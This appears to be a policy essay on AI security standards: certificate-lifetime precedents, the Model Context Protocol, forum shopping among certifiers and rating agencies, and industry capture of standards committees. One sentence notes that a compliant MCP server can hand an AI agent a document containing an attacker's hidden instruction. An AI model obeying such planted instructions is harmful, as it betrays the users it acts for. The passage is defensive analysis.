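Certificate issuers almost unanimously defeated the first proposal to shorten certificate lifetimes, CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017). They also defeated CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), which would have cut the maximum lifetime from 825 days to about a year. Apple then acted alone, and from September 2020 its products rejected new certificates valid for more than 398 days. DigiCert's *One-Year Public-Trust SSL Certificates*, an issuer's notice to customers, pointed out that the Forum had voted down a similar limit and that Apple's decision affected every issuer and website owner. Google's *Certificate Lifetimes*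 announced the same limit for Chrome. The Forum then added the 398-day limit to its own rules.

In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), members agreed to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. No member opposed it, but this is weak evidence that issuers had changed their minds, because they had seen what happened after an earlier no vote. The gradual schedule may also have made the proposal easier to accept. The Taiwanese issuer TWCA, quoted in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, abstained. It agreed that shorter lifetimes reduce risk but called the last step, from 100 days to 47, too drastic, and warned that sites unable to automate renewals might give up encryption. The first reduction has taken effect. According to *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*, the issuer SSL.com has sold 198-day certificates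 since March 2026.

### The Model Context Protocol

TCP/IP spread mainly because it took little money or effort to try and each new user made it more valuable to the next. Certificate rules brought issuers more work and few new customers, so the rules needed a gatekeeper, a company or group that could exclude those who didn't comply. HTML falls in between because WHATWG's version was easy to adopt and WHATWG's members also controlled the browsers that displayed it.

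The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a good test of these conditions in AI. It gives AI applications a common way to connect to outside tools and data, such as a company's calendar or customer records. Connecting ten applications to fifty tools could need 500 separate connectors without a common protocol, but only 60 adapters with one, because each application and each tool needs just one. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* attributes MCP's quick growth partly to its being open from the beginning. ERP Today's *Anthropic Set to Donate MCP to New Linux Foundation Agentic AI Foundation* reports that by the end of 2025 there were more than 10,000 public MCP servers, the programs that make tools available through the protocol. That figure doesn't show how many of the servers were in use, but the main AI companies, including Anthropic's rivals,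 had added MCP to their products.

Anthropic gave up sole control of MCP only after this success. On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation, with MCP as one of its first projects. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol* names Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as co-founders and Google, Microsoft and AWS among the supporters. The Stack found that eight companies had each paid $350,000 for "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". Anthropic said MCP's existing maintainers would continue to run it, so these payments did not directly buy a say over the protocol's text.

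Shared governance therefore cannot explain why MCP spread in its first year. It probably makes companies more willing to depend on MCP, since Anthropic can no longer change the terms in its own favor. The Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation before it had a widely used protocol, and OpenAI and Anthropic still did not join. A neutral host seems to help a standard more when companies already want to use it.

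### Why safety standards are harder to spread

MCP is an interoperability standard, which lets products from different makers work together. A company that adopts it gains access to thousands of tools at once. The company usually discovers mistakes quickly because the connection fails.

Protecting a model's weights from theft brings no such reward. The developer pays immediately, the model works no better, and unless someone tries to steal the weights, the developer learns little about how well the protection works. Much of the benefit goes to strangers who might have been harmed by someone using a stolen model. Competition makes this worse because a developer that spends little on security can undercut a rival that spends heavily, whereas each developer that adopts MCP makes the protocol more useful to everyone else who has it.

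The success of an interoperability standard is also poor evidence of security. An MCP server can follow the protocol fully while giving an AI agent a document that contains an attacker's hidden instruction.

Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that private standards are the most promising realistic way to govern AI, and cite the internet, mobile networks and encryption as precedents. They acknowledge that such standards are not binding and that industry can capture them, but think good institutional design and government support can manage these problems. The internet precedent is strongest for protocols such as MCP and weaker for safety, because the web's certificate rules depended on browser makers that could overrule the certificate issuers.

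Some safety measures reward the company that adopts them. A bank that limits what its payment agent can spend protects its own money. Engineers can also tie a safety measure to something people want. Browser makers supported HTTP/2, a faster way to load web pages, only over encrypted connections, so a site owner who wanted the speed had to get a certificate. The makers of AI assistants could similarly offer their most useful connections only to tools that identify themselves and accept limited permissions.

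### Who could be the gatekeeper for AI?

An AI assistant that connects to outside tools is the closest equivalent to a browser. Its maker can block a tool that fails a security test, and users will hardly mind if there are good substitutes. This gives AI developers power over toolmakers, but a standard for frontier developers would need a gatekeeper with power over those developers.

Model hosts such as Hugging Face could refuse to distribute models that fail a security test. But people who have already downloaded a model keep their copies and can post them elsewhere. Refusals also wouldn't affect many of the most capable models, which are closed and whose developers don't distribute them through public hosts.

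App stores have more control over their market. Apple's rules for iPhone apps prevented Google from applying its decision on Entrust to Chrome on iPhones. A developer that wants to reach most phone users needs both Apple's store and Google's. However, store reviewers examine the app, while the model usually runs on a remote server, where the developer can replace it without submitting a new app. Many businesses also bypass app stores by using models through the web or connecting their own software to them directly.

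Cloud providers could stop a developer that relies on their computers from running a model, but some frontier developers, such as Google, own their data centres. Checking compliance with a security standard would also be harder than checking a certificate. A browser can instantly read a certificate's expiry date, but a cloud provider would need the developer's cooperation, and probably an auditor, to learn which employees can copy a model's weights.

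Cloud providers also lack the power that let Apple shorten certificate lifetimes by itself. A website has to work in every major browser, so any one major browser maker could impose a stricter rule on all certificate issuers. But an AI developer can rent computing power from any provider with enough of it, so if one refuses to serve it, it can go to another with easier terms.

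## When can companies shop for the most convenient standard?

An AI developer that moves to a less demanding cloud provider is choosing who will judge it, and companies can choose among standards bodies and certifiers in the same way. This is called forum shopping, a term from law for filing a lawsuit in whichever court seems most likely to favour the person suing. A company that has designed a way to identify AI agents could take it to ISO, CoSAI or the IETF, and might prefer whichever asks for the fewest changes. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't change the standard, but it can talk to several certifiers and hire the one that seems likely to find the fewest problems.

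Choosing a standard for convenience is often harmless. A company may choose CoSAI because it publishes quickly, or a certifier because it has an office nearby. The choice does harm when a company gets an endorsement that its system doesn't deserve and somebody relies on that endorsement.

### Why the friendliest judge may be a bad choice

A certificate that anyone can get persuades nobody, so a company has reason to avoid a certifier with a reputation for passing everything. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, worked out how far a company should go in the other direction. In their model, a "sponsor" owns a technology and wants users to adopt it. As Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model, the users' benefit is the sum *a* + *b* + *c*:

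- *a* is how attractive the technology looks to everyone, given its rivals.
- *b* is its hidden quality, which neither the sponsor nor the users know.
- *c* is the value of the sponsor's concessions to users, such as free licences for its patents.

The sponsor first chooses a standards body and a level of concessions. The body then studies the technology, learns *b* and decides whether to endorse it. To decide, it adds the users' benefit to α times the sponsor's profit, where α measures its friendliness to sponsors. If α is zero, the body endorses the technology only when users would gain, but if α is high, it may accept somewhat worse outcomes for users because the sponsor's weighted profit outweighs their loss. Finally, the users decide whether to adopt the technology. They know how friendly the body is to sponsors, so they trust a friendlier body's endorsement less.

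A standards body that is friendlier to sponsors endorses more technologies, but each endorsement raises users' expectations less. A sponsor therefore does best with the friendliest body that can still persuade users. The sponsor of an attractive technology can choose a friendly body and concede little, because users need little persuasion, while the sponsor of a weak technology needs a stricter body and must concede more. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) reaches the related conclusion that a standards body can certify effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests.

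Chiao and colleagues tested these predictions on the rules of 59 standards bodies, most of them in information technology, telecommunications and electronics. They scored each body's friendliness to sponsors by giving it one point each for being a special interest group, having only companies as members, approving standards by simple majority, and having been founded after 1995. They scored concessions by how generously the body made sponsors license their patents and by whether it made them accept its rulings in disputes.

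As predicted, friendlier bodies demanded fewer concessions. The correlation between the two scores was −0.53, and the relationship remained when the researchers allowed for differences between technologies. Bodies that required free patent licences averaged 0.6 points for friendliness, compared with 1.6 for the rest. But only about 9% of the bodies required free licences, so the lower average comes from around five organisations.

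The researchers couldn't observe each technology's quality, so they used the maturity of standards in its field as a proxy. They reasoned that users face less technical uncertainty in a mature field and should find its standards more attractive. Standards bodies in mature fields were indeed friendlier to sponsors. This is weaker evidence, because a mature field may also have more patent holders with the money and experience to set up a body that suits them.

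The link between friendliness and concessions was clearer in fields with many standards bodies, which makes sense because sponsors there have more choice. But the study compared written rules as of October 2002. It did not follow any company from one body to another, and it left out bodies that had already failed.

Companies can also press a standards body to change its rules instead of going elsewhere. In 1993 ETSI, which now publishes a security standard for AI, proposed automatically licensing the essential patents of any member that did not disclose them within 180 days of a project's start. It abandoned the idea in 1995 under pressure from information technology firms.

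Patent terms matter less for AI security, where a comparable concession would be to let outsiders attack a model or to report its failures. If the theory applies here, an unknown start-up would have to accept tough testing, such as the quarterly attacks that AIUC-1 requires, while a famous developer could sell the same product with a certificate for the company's management. Customers demand less proof from a company they already trust, so this could happen without anyone cheating.

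### An illustration with numbers

In a hypothetical example, a bank is choosing among 100 AI systems and, before seeing any certificate, gives each a 0.4 probability of being sound. It will buy a system only if that probability reaches 0.7. A certifier passes every sound system and a share *q* of the unsound ones. The probability that a certified system is sound is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*q*).

If *q* is 0.25, the certifier passes the 40 sound systems and 15 of the 60 unsound ones. About 73% of the certified systems are sound, so the bank buys. If *q* is 0.5, the certifier passes 30 unsound systems, only 57% of the certified systems are sound, and the bank refuses. The most lenient certifier that can still persuade the bank has a *q* of about 0.29.

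If the bank had started with a probability of 0.6, *q* could be as high as 0.64. A vendor with a better reputation could therefore use a certifier that passes more than twice the share of unsound systems.

| Share of unsound systems that pass | Bank's belief after a certificate, starting from 0.4 | Starting from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

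Now suppose every certified product carries the same label, so the bank can no longer tell how strict the certifier was. A vendor with a doubtful system will choose the laxest certifier. A vendor with a sound system would pass anywhere, so it has no reason to pay extra for a strict one. If the laxest certifier has a *q* of 0.9, it passes 94 of the 100 systems, and a certificate raises the bank's belief that a system is sound only from 0.4 to 0.43. The bank stops relying on the label. Vendors of sound systems lose the most, because they can no longer show that their systems are better.

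Accreditation could prevent this if it kept the laxest certifiers out. The bank wouldn't need to know which certifier a vendor had used, as long as it trusted the accreditor to keep *q* below 0.29 for every certifier.

Certification can be lax even when each certifier is strict, if vendors may try one certifier after another. Suppose two certifiers each pass a quarter of unsound systems, and their mistakes are independent. A vendor that can try both will get an unsound system past at least one of them 44% of the time. If the bank sees only the successful result, it should put the chance that the system is sound at about 60%, which is too low for it to buy.

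In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) explain why buyers rarely hear about failed applications. Sellers want rejections kept secret, and certifiers go along because they need sellers' business. Sellers therefore often apply to a demanding certifier first and, if rejected, move quietly to an easier one. Buyers learn to suspect that anyone with the easier certificate has failed elsewhere, which gives sellers another reason to start with the demanding certifier.

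### Evidence from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and investors use it for free, so the agency has a reason to please the borrower. It also has a reason to be accurate, because investors will ignore an agency that is often wrong.

Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the credit rating business, and many policymakers thought that more competition would improve it. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this by studying the rise of a third agency, Fitch. In a typical industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn could therefore check whether the older agencies' ratings changed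 more in industries where Fitch had gained more market share.

Where Fitch's share was larger, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to the interest that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, firms that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

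Becker and Milbourn think this decline happened because competition reduced the profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, so the older agencies put less effort into protecting theirs. Since many bonds take ten years or more to mature, an agency's mistakes can stay hidden for a long time. Becker and Milbourn don't blame shopping. Moody's and S&P rate almost every publicly issued American corporate bond whether or not the borrower pays, so a borrower can't escape a bad rating by going to Fitch.

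Competition evidently doesn't always make rating agencies more lenient. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute Becker and Milbourn's finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They used the same measure of competition but controlled differently for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite research showing that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after a second agency entered.

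*Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* gives more direct evidence of shopping. It estimates which agencies tend to be generous to which firms, and finds that new bonds are more likely to have ratings from the agencies that favour the firm, especially when the bond has only one rating. Firms also often delay a less favourable rating until they have sold the bond. The effects are larger for complex bonds that are hard to rate, so shopping may be a particular problem for AI systems, which are also complex and hard to assess. Bonds with generous ratings default more often, but investors allow for the bias, as the bank in the example did when it knew how strict each certifier was.

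Investors have less reason to correct for a generous rating when they gain from it. American life insurers must hold more capital against riskier bonds, and regulators use ratings to decide how much. Some bonds have private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to whoever pays for them. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, report that life insurers' holdings of these bonds grew tenfold after 2017, to $478 billion in 2025.

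Insurers may use private ratings to protect confidential information or to get more lenient ratings. Drexler and Polacek tested these explanations using capital rules proposed in 2017 by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state regulation. The rules would cost some insurers more than others, and the insurers that stood to lose more increased their use of private ratings by more. If confidentiality were the motive, both groups should have used private ratings about equally.

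Drexler and Polacek then compared about 10,000 privately rated securities with about 76,000 publicly rated ones that insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. The privately rated bonds defaulted more often than publicly rated ones with similar ratings, as if their ratings had been inflated by about one notch, the smallest step on the scale, and by three notches among investment-grade bonds. They also found that privately rated bonds were harder to sell, which explained part of the higher interest they paid. Attributing all of that extra interest to inflated ratings would therefore overstate the inflation.

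Columbia Business School's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) summarises separate research that also found private ratings more inflated and less accurate than public ones. KBRA, a rating agency with a stake in the answer, questions that research in *Private Credit: Much Ado About Nothing*. The NAIC has agreed to let its staff challenge ratings that seem unreasonable. Drexler and Polacek give January 2026 as the start date for this power, but KBRA writes that the start has been delayed.

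### Private regulators that compete for AI developers

A law that rewards AI developers for getting a certificate could create the same problem. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, is the best-known proposal for competing private regulators. In their plan, a government would license several private regulators, and each AI company would have to choose one but could switch. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would regulate.

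Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version of the idea. A government commission would license private bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry. A developer that opted in would have to meet one body's safety and security standards and pass a yearly audit. In return, it would get a safe harbour from tort (civil wrong) lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models. It would not be protected if the harm came from its own use of a model, or if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

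Ball gives several reasons to license more than one body. A single regulator tends to make its rules longer and more expensive, while competitors would have reason to keep costs down. They could also try different methods, such as using AI agents to monitor developers continuously, and specialise. One might write rules for open models, which developers can't monitor after release, and another for start-ups that sell agents. These benefits are plausible, since nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier developer.

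Lerner and Tirole's model also lends some support to letting companies choose. The working-paper version, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, finds that regulation can't improve on private choices when a standard is only mildly attractive. But the sponsor in their model has to persuade users who know how friendly each certifier is. In Ball's system, the most lenient licensed body would grant the same safe harbour as the strictest. A developer that chose the lenient body would lose some customers' trust, but it might accept that in exchange for easy protection from lawsuits. Private bodies could then compete for developers' fees by requiring less and less of them.

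The small number of frontier developers makes this danger worse. A private body with four large clients would lose perhaps a quarter of its income if one of them left, so even a polite threat to switch could influence an audit.

#### Revoking licences

Ball's main safeguard is that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the safe harbour for every developer that body had certified. Suppose two developers choose the most lenient body, and one releases a model that causes a disaster. The other could lose its protection too, even if it had done nothing wrong. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a body that accepted careless ones.

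Revocation would probably deter outright neglect, such as ignoring a developer's violations. It would work less well against a body that wrote weak rules and enforced them faithfully, unless the commission noticed the weakness when it granted or renewed the licence. The threat also weakens as a lenient body certifies more developers. If it had certified most of the leading ones, revoking its licence would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once, and officials might hesitate.

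A smaller safe harbour would leave developers with more to lose from a bad certificate. Ball suggests it could cover only incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. For larger incidents, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise, or the developer could lose its protection entirely. Ball warns that fewer developers might join if the protection were weaker.

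#### Setting minimum outcomes

Lawmakers could also set results that every private body must achieve, and let the bodies compete only over how to achieve them. Ball proposes doing this later, when there is more data on harm, and says one possible measure is the number of incidents that damage property or injure people.

That would work best for frequent harms. If one body's clients were responsible for far more AI-assisted fraud than another's, the difference would show up within a year or two. But thieves may not steal a frontier model's weights for many years, even if its developer protects them badly, so a lax body could have a perfect record until the first theft. For rare harms, lawmakers would have to set minimum requirements for the precautions themselves, such as how well a developer's defences must withstand a simulated theft, which would leave private bodies less room to experiment.

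#### Publishing failure rates

If certifiers had to publish how many applicants they failed, buyers could try to identify the lax certifiers. In the bank example, a certifier that passed 90% of unsound systems would fail 6 applicants in 100, while one that passed 25% of them would fail 45.

Comparing a strict certifier's failure rate with a lax one's is fair only if both have similar applicants. If 90% of the strict certifier's applicants had secure systems, it would fail only 7.5% of them, and buyers could easily mistake it for the lax one. A government could avoid this problem by sending every certifier the same few systems, some with deliberate flaws, and publishing how many flaws each certifier found.

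Publishing the names of rejected applicants would be a bigger step. Farhi and colleagues found that forcing certifiers to reveal rejections would help sellers as a group but could leave buyers with less information about quality. One likely reason is that sellers who feared a public rejection would go straight to the easier certifier, so buyers would not learn which of them could have passed the harder test.

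#### Assigning auditors at random

Assigning auditors at random would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient one. Developers could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and the government could draw each year's auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms. An auditor could not then win audit work by being lenient, although it might still hope for consulting work from the developer later.

A lottery would sacrifice some of the competition that Ball wants, and it is less useful if only two or three firms have the skills and security clearances to examine a frontier developer. A compromise would let developers choose whose standard to follow but not who checks their compliance. It would need minimum requirements, because developers could still choose the weakest standard.

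### What AI developers have chosen so far

AI companies have chosen among forums many times, but their motives are hard to establish. Anthropic gave MCP to the Linux Foundation instead of the IETF or ISO, which kept the protocol's existing maintainers in charge. That was convenient, but a slower process at the IETF or ISO could also have held MCP back.

Joining many standards bodies, as Google and Microsoft have, makes shopping easier because a company can take a proposal to whichever body is most receptive, but membership alone doesn't show that a company is shopping. A refusal to join is also ambiguous. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may have stayed out of the Open Secure AI Alliance to avoid sharing their failures, or only because it promotes open models. xAI is a clearer example of a developer picking the rules it preferred, because it signed only the safety and security chapter of the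 EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Companies can get a similar benefit by limiting what the auditor examines, as Google, Microsoft and AWS did for their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. This may be a sensible start for a very large company, but a company that can leave a troublesome product out of an audit has less need to look for a lenient auditor.

It would be hard to tell whether companies also shop among certifiers, because the market is young and a certificate doesn't record whether its holder first tried elsewhere. Researchers who study bonds can compare several agencies' ratings of the same firm, but few companies would pay two certifiers for the same AI audit. Accreditors could require certifiers to report failed and abandoned audits to them in confidence. Accreditors could then see whether companies that fail with one certifier soon pass with another, and which certifiers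 those companies choose.

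## How can a standard be captured by those it should bind?

A company that cannot find a lenient standards body may try to make an existing one more lenient, as information technology firms did when they pressed ETSI to drop its patent proposal. Asking for a change is ordinary influence. A body is captured only when those it should constrain gain control of it and its rules then serve them at other people's expense.

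### Influence, expertise and capture

Definitions of capture vary widely. *Law Proofing the Future (2026)*, a law article, quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which covers any process by which special interests affect what a state does. By that definition, a developer correcting a technical error in a draft law counts as capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, counts an outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this narrower definition, a committee has not been captured if it writes a weak standard through carelessness, or if it adopts a good rule because companies lobbied for it.

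The public interest is hard to define. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. A more practical test of capture is whether a rule favours insiders and differs from what a balanced body would have chosen. In a balanced body, developers, customers, independent experts and the people at risk would all have real influence.

Developers might persuade a committee to delete a requirement that outsiders attack a model before its release. If they show that the attacks would reveal nothing useful, and independent engineers can check this, the committee is relying honestly on expertise. If the developers' only apparent reason is the cost, and the independent members object and lose, the case that developers have captured the committee is much stronger. Evidence could come from successive drafts, the record of objections, or another body's rules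 for the same problem.

A captured rule can also be too strict. In the classic theory, which Mueller and Yoo trace to the economist George Stigler's 1971 work, established companies welcome regulation that keeps new competitors out.

### Buying seats and filling rooms

The consortium CoSAI limits each sponsor to one steering committee seat, so no single company can outvote the rest, but the sponsors together can still outvote everyone else. If the committee considered requiring human approval of an agent's large payments, sponsors that sell fast, unsupervised agents could each vote no without breaking a rule or consulting one another. This matters little while CoSAI's guidance is only advice, but would matter more if buyers or governments began to rely on it.

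Fees also affect who takes part. A large AI company can easily afford the $350,000 price of influence over the Agentic AI Foundation, but most consumer groups can't. At formal standards bodies, a multinational can buy influence by joining the national body of every country where it has a branch. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) cites an expert who described a meeting where people from seven countries, all with the same line manager, made very similar points, which gave the appearance of consensus.

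The best-documented example of packing a meeting comes from the American building trade. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes an electrical code that many states and cities copy into law. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, asked the association to approve its product too. A professional panel agreed, so the proposal needed only a simple majority at the annual meeting.

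Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. The steel group spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, and its leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, and few had the technical documents needed to follow the meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, so it would have passed if five recruits had stayed at home.

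The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel group had not violated the rules, although it had circumvented them. Indian Head then sued under antitrust law. A jury found that Allied had subverted the process and awarded $3.8 million for lost profits, which the law tripled. Allied argued that it was immune because governments copied the code, and American companies may generally lobby governments together, even to hurt a competitor. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988, reproduced by FindLaw). It held that following a private association's rules does not by itself make such conduct lawful, because the rules may fail to stop members with a financial stake from biasing the result.

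Allied had scientific reason to fear that burning plastic conduit would release toxic fumes in high-rise buildings, and the jury accepted that it acted partly from a genuine belief that the conduit was unsafe. But the 1984 edition of the code allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys. A balanced meeting might have reached that compromise in 1980 instead of keeping plastic conduit out of every building, as the packed meeting did.

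### Who writes the draft?

A company may not need a majority to capture a standard if it writes the draft that others amend. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, said drafting often starts with a blank page and a call for contributions. A company with an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

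Companies can also influence an agenda by publishing their own rules first, though an early draft may be the best one available. Wei and colleagues give Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy as an example, but add that such self-regulation can be beneficial.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe shows how much a first draft matters and how hard capture is to prove. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the EU's AI Act, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. According to an expert who served on both JTC 21 and its international counterpart, SC 42, large technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 at SC 42 and was also the editor of the European project.

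ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act addresses risk to people's health, safety and rights. A company using the ISO definition could weigh harm to people against its own profits. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the ISO text line by line, keep what fitted the law and replace what didn't. The argument delayed the work by more than a year.

The expert said that nobody at SC 42 had challenged the definition until the European law gave them something to compare it with. This is the kind of evidence the test requires, because a body with a different duty rejected a rule that suited companies. But SC 42 may have adopted the definition out of habit rather than to favor companies, since ISO and IEC expect their standards to use a common definition of risk. Some people involved suspected companies of delaying the European work on purpose, but Corporate Europe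 Observatory offers no direct evidence of that.

Whether a provision is a requirement or a recommendation can matter just as much, because a company can ignore recommendations and still conform to the standard. The same expert blamed lobbying for the number of ISO/IEC provisions that remained recommendations.

### Private data and fixed costs

Committees also depend on companies for facts. A developer may be the only one who knows how often its staff copy model weights or how many attacks its safeguards have stopped. If it tells a committee that a control would be useless, the other members may have no way to check. In nine of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, experts named this kind of "information management" as a way companies exert influence. One example was OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

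A developer may withhold data in good faith, because a full account of its defences would help thieves. The committee could ask an independent examiner to inspect the data in confidence, or treat the claim as unproven. A developer that rejects both options is asking the committee to take its word, which goes beyond relying on the developer's expertise.

Large companies can also gain from a rule that costs everyone the same amount. Suppose a standard requires an audit that costs €200,000 a year. A developer with revenue of €1 billion would spend 0.02% of it on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of €2 million would spend 10%. The large developer might support the rule even if a cheaper audit would protect customers equally well.

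High costs alone don't show capture, because some protections are expensive for any company that handles a dangerous system. A committee that rejects a cheaper, equally good method without giving a reason is more suspect. Capture through costly requirements probably matters less among frontier developers. One expert told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. They could still matter to small companies that build agents on other developers' models.

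### When companies fight one another

Companies on a committee often want different things, which can keep any one of them from controlling the committee but also slows its work. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measured the delay at the IETF. Private companies supplied about half of the IETF's participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001.

Simcoe studied 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of organisations on a working group's mailing list with addresses ending in .com or .net, and called this the "suit-to-beard ratio". But a group with many companies might be slow only because its technology was difficult.

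To separate commercial conflict from other causes of delay, Simcoe compared two types of document that go through the same IETF publication process. Companies have a reason to fight over standards because the IETF endorses them, but much less reason to fight over informational and experimental documents, which it publishes without endorsement. A difficult technology or a slow chair should delay both types, so Simcoe attributed only the extra delay for standards to commercial conflict.

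Standards took 7.8 days longer for each additional percentage point of commercial participation, so the increase of about 30 points during the 1990s added almost eight months. Other versions of the comparison gave estimates of 5.4 to 12.3 days per point. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because these authors had less to offer in a compromise.

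These figures measure delay rather than capture. Simcoe didn't find that the finished standards favoured companies, and the extra time may have improved some of the standards. The delay may even be a sign that nobody controlled the process. Microsoft and AOL, for instance, both submitted proposals for instant messaging while competing over it, and neither could impose its own.

Safety standards may produce less conflict among developers. Developers that compete fiercely for customers may all prefer the same cheap rule on protecting model weights, so a committee of developers could agree on it quickly. Fast agreement is therefore poor evidence that a committee is free of capture, especially if the people who would bear the risk had no seat on it.

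### Who sits on the European AI standards committee?

JTC 21's membership matters because companies that follow its standards will be presumed to comply with the AI Act once the EU officially lists those standards. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of participants, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attends. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found 143 people who said they belonged to the committee or whom others described as members. It found most of them on LinkedIn and a few on conference profiles and similar pages.

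| Affiliation | People identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| All others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had one representative each. Nearly a quarter worked for American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Huawei also had four.

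The count is incomplete. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved and that no official statistics existed. If the number was 200 and all 143 belonged, companies and consultancies could have made up from 39% to 68% of the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who advertised their membership, but consultants who sell their expertise may have more reason to mention it than trade union officials do. The Commission acknowledged that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

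A headcount of experts is also a poor guide to votes, because individual experts debate the drafts in working groups but national delegations vote on them. Industry was strong in the national committees too. Only two of the 89 members of Britain's committee came from civil society, and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch committee came from industry. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. Leaders have to present the position their national committee has agreed on, so Microsoft gained influence over discussion but not three votes of its own.

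These figures show that companies were well placed to capture JTC 21, but not that they did. In the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the committee did not give the large technology companies what they reportedly wanted.

Corporate Europe Observatory later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It argued that the Commission should have made CEN and CENELEC publish the committee's members and the interests they represented, and should have ensured a better balance. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026). That outcome clears the Commission but doesn't settle whether companies had too much influence over the standards.

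### What policy experts saw in 2024

Wei and colleagues, one of whom was a fellow at the research organisation RAND, looked at American AI policy more broadly. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society. The experts mentioned agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Only one expert mentioned procedural obstruction, and suspected companies of deliberately delaying AI standards bodies.

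Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or no rules, than about strict ones that would keep competitors out. Several also thought private standards bodies and auditors were vulnerable to capture, because companies have more money and can send more staff to the standards bodies, and because auditors attend the same events as the companies they assess.

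The interviews record what informed people believed before governments had begun to enforce rules for general-purpose AI. The researchers didn't choose the experts at random, and they contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* returns to the subject with a new classification of industry tactics. It draws on experience with the tobacco, drug and oil industries, where campaigners have called for binding rules on companies' contact with government.

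### What only developers know

The main defence of industry's large role is that developers know things nobody else does. Mueller and Yoo point out that people who build AI systems see new failures first and can test whether a precaution works in practice. Governments struggle to hire them because a new AI PhD can earn as much as $800,000 in the private sector. A committee without developers might require a control that is useless or impossible to implement.

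Developers' technical knowledge is a strong reason to hear them, but a much weaker reason to let them decide. An engineer can explain how a control works and what it costs without voting on whether to require it. A developer may also know better than anyone how likely its weights are to be stolen, but that doesn't entitle it to decide how much risk from a theft the public should accept, because that is not a technical question.

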